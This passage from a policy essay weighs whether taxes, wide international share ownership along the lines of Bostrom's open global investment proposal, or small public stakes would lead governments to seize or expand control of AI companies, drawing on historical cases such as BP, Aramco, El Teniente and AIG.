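History suggests that a tax can replace a seizure when the government mainly wants money. The United States taxed its oil companies in 1980 and left them in private hands. In Britain, the Labour Party had once promised to take back some of the gas, water, electricity and telephone companies that the Conservatives had privatized. When Labour returned to power in 1997, it left the companies with their shareholders and imposed a one-time windfall tax, arguing that the state had sold them too cheaply. The tax raised about £5.2 billion. Norway taxes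 its oil companies much more heavily, but it also founded a state oil company, so its example shows only that heavy taxation and state ownership can coexist.

High taxes did not protect the foreign oil companies in Venezuela or Saudi Arabia, where the governments were already collecting most of the profit when they took full ownership in the 1970s. Both governments must have wanted something besides revenue, such as control over production or the prestige of ownership. A heavy tax on AI companies would similarly do little to satisfy people who want to control the technology or who resent the industry's billionaires.

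### Would wide ownership protect the companies?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would protect AI companies by giving more people a reason to defend them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. In his main example, investors from any one country could own up to perhaps 20% of the company. The American government would still regulate it but would promise not to nationalize it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would also spread its data centers across several countries, whose governments could seize them if Washington broke its promise.

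Bostrom is one of the few writers on AI governance to treat profit as a reason for seizure. He expects the profits of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, to be "a tempting political target". Defense contractors protect themselves partly by placing factories in important political districts, but AI companies will employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for destroying jobs. Bostrom therefore thinks they need support from "political and economic elites", who would personally benefit from protecting the companies if they owned shares.

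Wide ownership would do less to win over ordinary voters, because shareholdings are so unequal. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of public equities. If AI shares followed the same pattern, Sanders's levy would cost the other 99% about $3.2 trillion of the $7 trillion, but as a group they would be entitled to 99% of the equal payments from the fund, worth more than twice what they lost. Foreign shareholders would make the levy even more attractive to Americans, since some of the cost would fall on people who cannot vote in the US.

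This calculation also weakens Axios's objection that the bill would take money from the savers it is supposed to help. Some people with large retirement accounts would lose overall, but most households would probably gain unless the levy badly damaged the companies.

Foreign ownership could also make a seizure more tempting, because many of the companies governments have seized belonged to foreigners. Bostrom answers that powerful foreign investors can retaliate, and that rival states would resent American AI less if they owned part of it. Foreign ownership would protect the company only if the investors' governments were willing to quarrel with the United States on its behalf.

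Bostrom's plan conflicts with using heavy taxes to prevent a seizure. A promise not to impose special taxes would reassure investors, but it would leave more of the profit for a later government to take. In the example above, a state that could collect only 21% had much more to gain from a seizure than one that collected 78%. The promise would also be hard to make credible, because a later Congress could repeal it.

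The historical evidence that wide ownership prevents seizures is also mixed. Britain's privatizations gave shares to millions of people, which may have helped persuade Labour to settle for a windfall tax. But millions of people also owned the private pension savings that Argentina took over in 2008 and Poland took in part in 2014. Both governments promised state pensions in exchange, so many savers may not have felt they were losing anything. Sanders's yearly payment could have the same effect on Americans who own AI shares through their pension funds.

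### Do small stakes grow?

Governments have sometimes used a partial stake as a step towards full ownership, but they have also kept stakes unchanged for decades or sold them.

| Government and company | Early stake | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and BP | 51% in 1914 | Sold almost all of it between 1977 and 1987 |
| Lower Saxony and Volkswagen | 20% in 1960 | Still has about 20% of the votes |
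| Chile and the El Teniente copper mine | 51% in 1967 | Took the rest in 1971 |
| Norway and Statoil | 100% in 1972 | Sold shares from 2001 and now owns 67% |
| Saudi Arabia and Aramco | 25% in 1973 | Owned 100% by 1980 |
| United States and AIG | Almost 80% in 2008 | Sold all of it by 2012 |
| United States and General Motors | 61% in 2009 | Sold all of it by 2013 |

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show how often stakes grow. But conditions differed across the cases, and the Chilean and Saudi stakes grew when the other owners were foreign, the industry supplied much of the government's income, and other states were making similar demands. Chile is the more worrying example for a company that hopes a deal will last, because Kennecott agreed to sell half of El Teniente in 1967 and Allende's government took the other half four years later without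 compensation.

The governments that later sold their stakes were all in rich countries with large stock markets, where they could find buyers at a good price. The United States is one of them. It bought stakes in AIG and General Motors during a crisis, didn't want to keep them, and sold them once the companies had recovered. A stake in a highly profitable AI company would be harder to give up, especially if it funded a yearly dividend to every household.

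Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the American exception. In 2012 the Treasury used the government's control of the two companies to take nearly all their profits, though it never increased its right to 79.9% of their common stock. The danger to other shareholders therefore depends on control as much as on the size of the stake. A donated 5% stake in OpenAI without votes would give the government little power to change the terms, while Sanders's commission would hold half the votes in every company.

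Wilkins and Tucker count Trump administration deals with more than two dozen companies within a year of the Intel agreement, in industries from energy to rare earths. Each new deal makes the next one seem more normal, and a future president could cite them all when asking for part of an AI company. But while the deals have given the government stakes in more companies, they are not evidence that it will go on to demand the rest of any company in which it already has a share.

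The strongest reason to expect a small public stake in AI companies to grow is that Sanders, a leading supporter of public ownership, has already said it would be too little. The Associated Press reports that he calls even his proposed 50% just a start, and Alex Karp of Palantir expects the left to want more within two years. A 5% gift would establish that the public deserves a share without settling its size, and politicians could then compete by promising more.

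Alaska's experience suggests that voters do not always respond to such promises. By 2020, Alaskans had received yearly payments from the Permanent Fund for almost four decades. That year, about 58% of voters rejected a proposal to raise taxes on the state's largest oilfields. Oil prices were low and oil companies spent heavily against the proposal, so the result might have been different in a boom.
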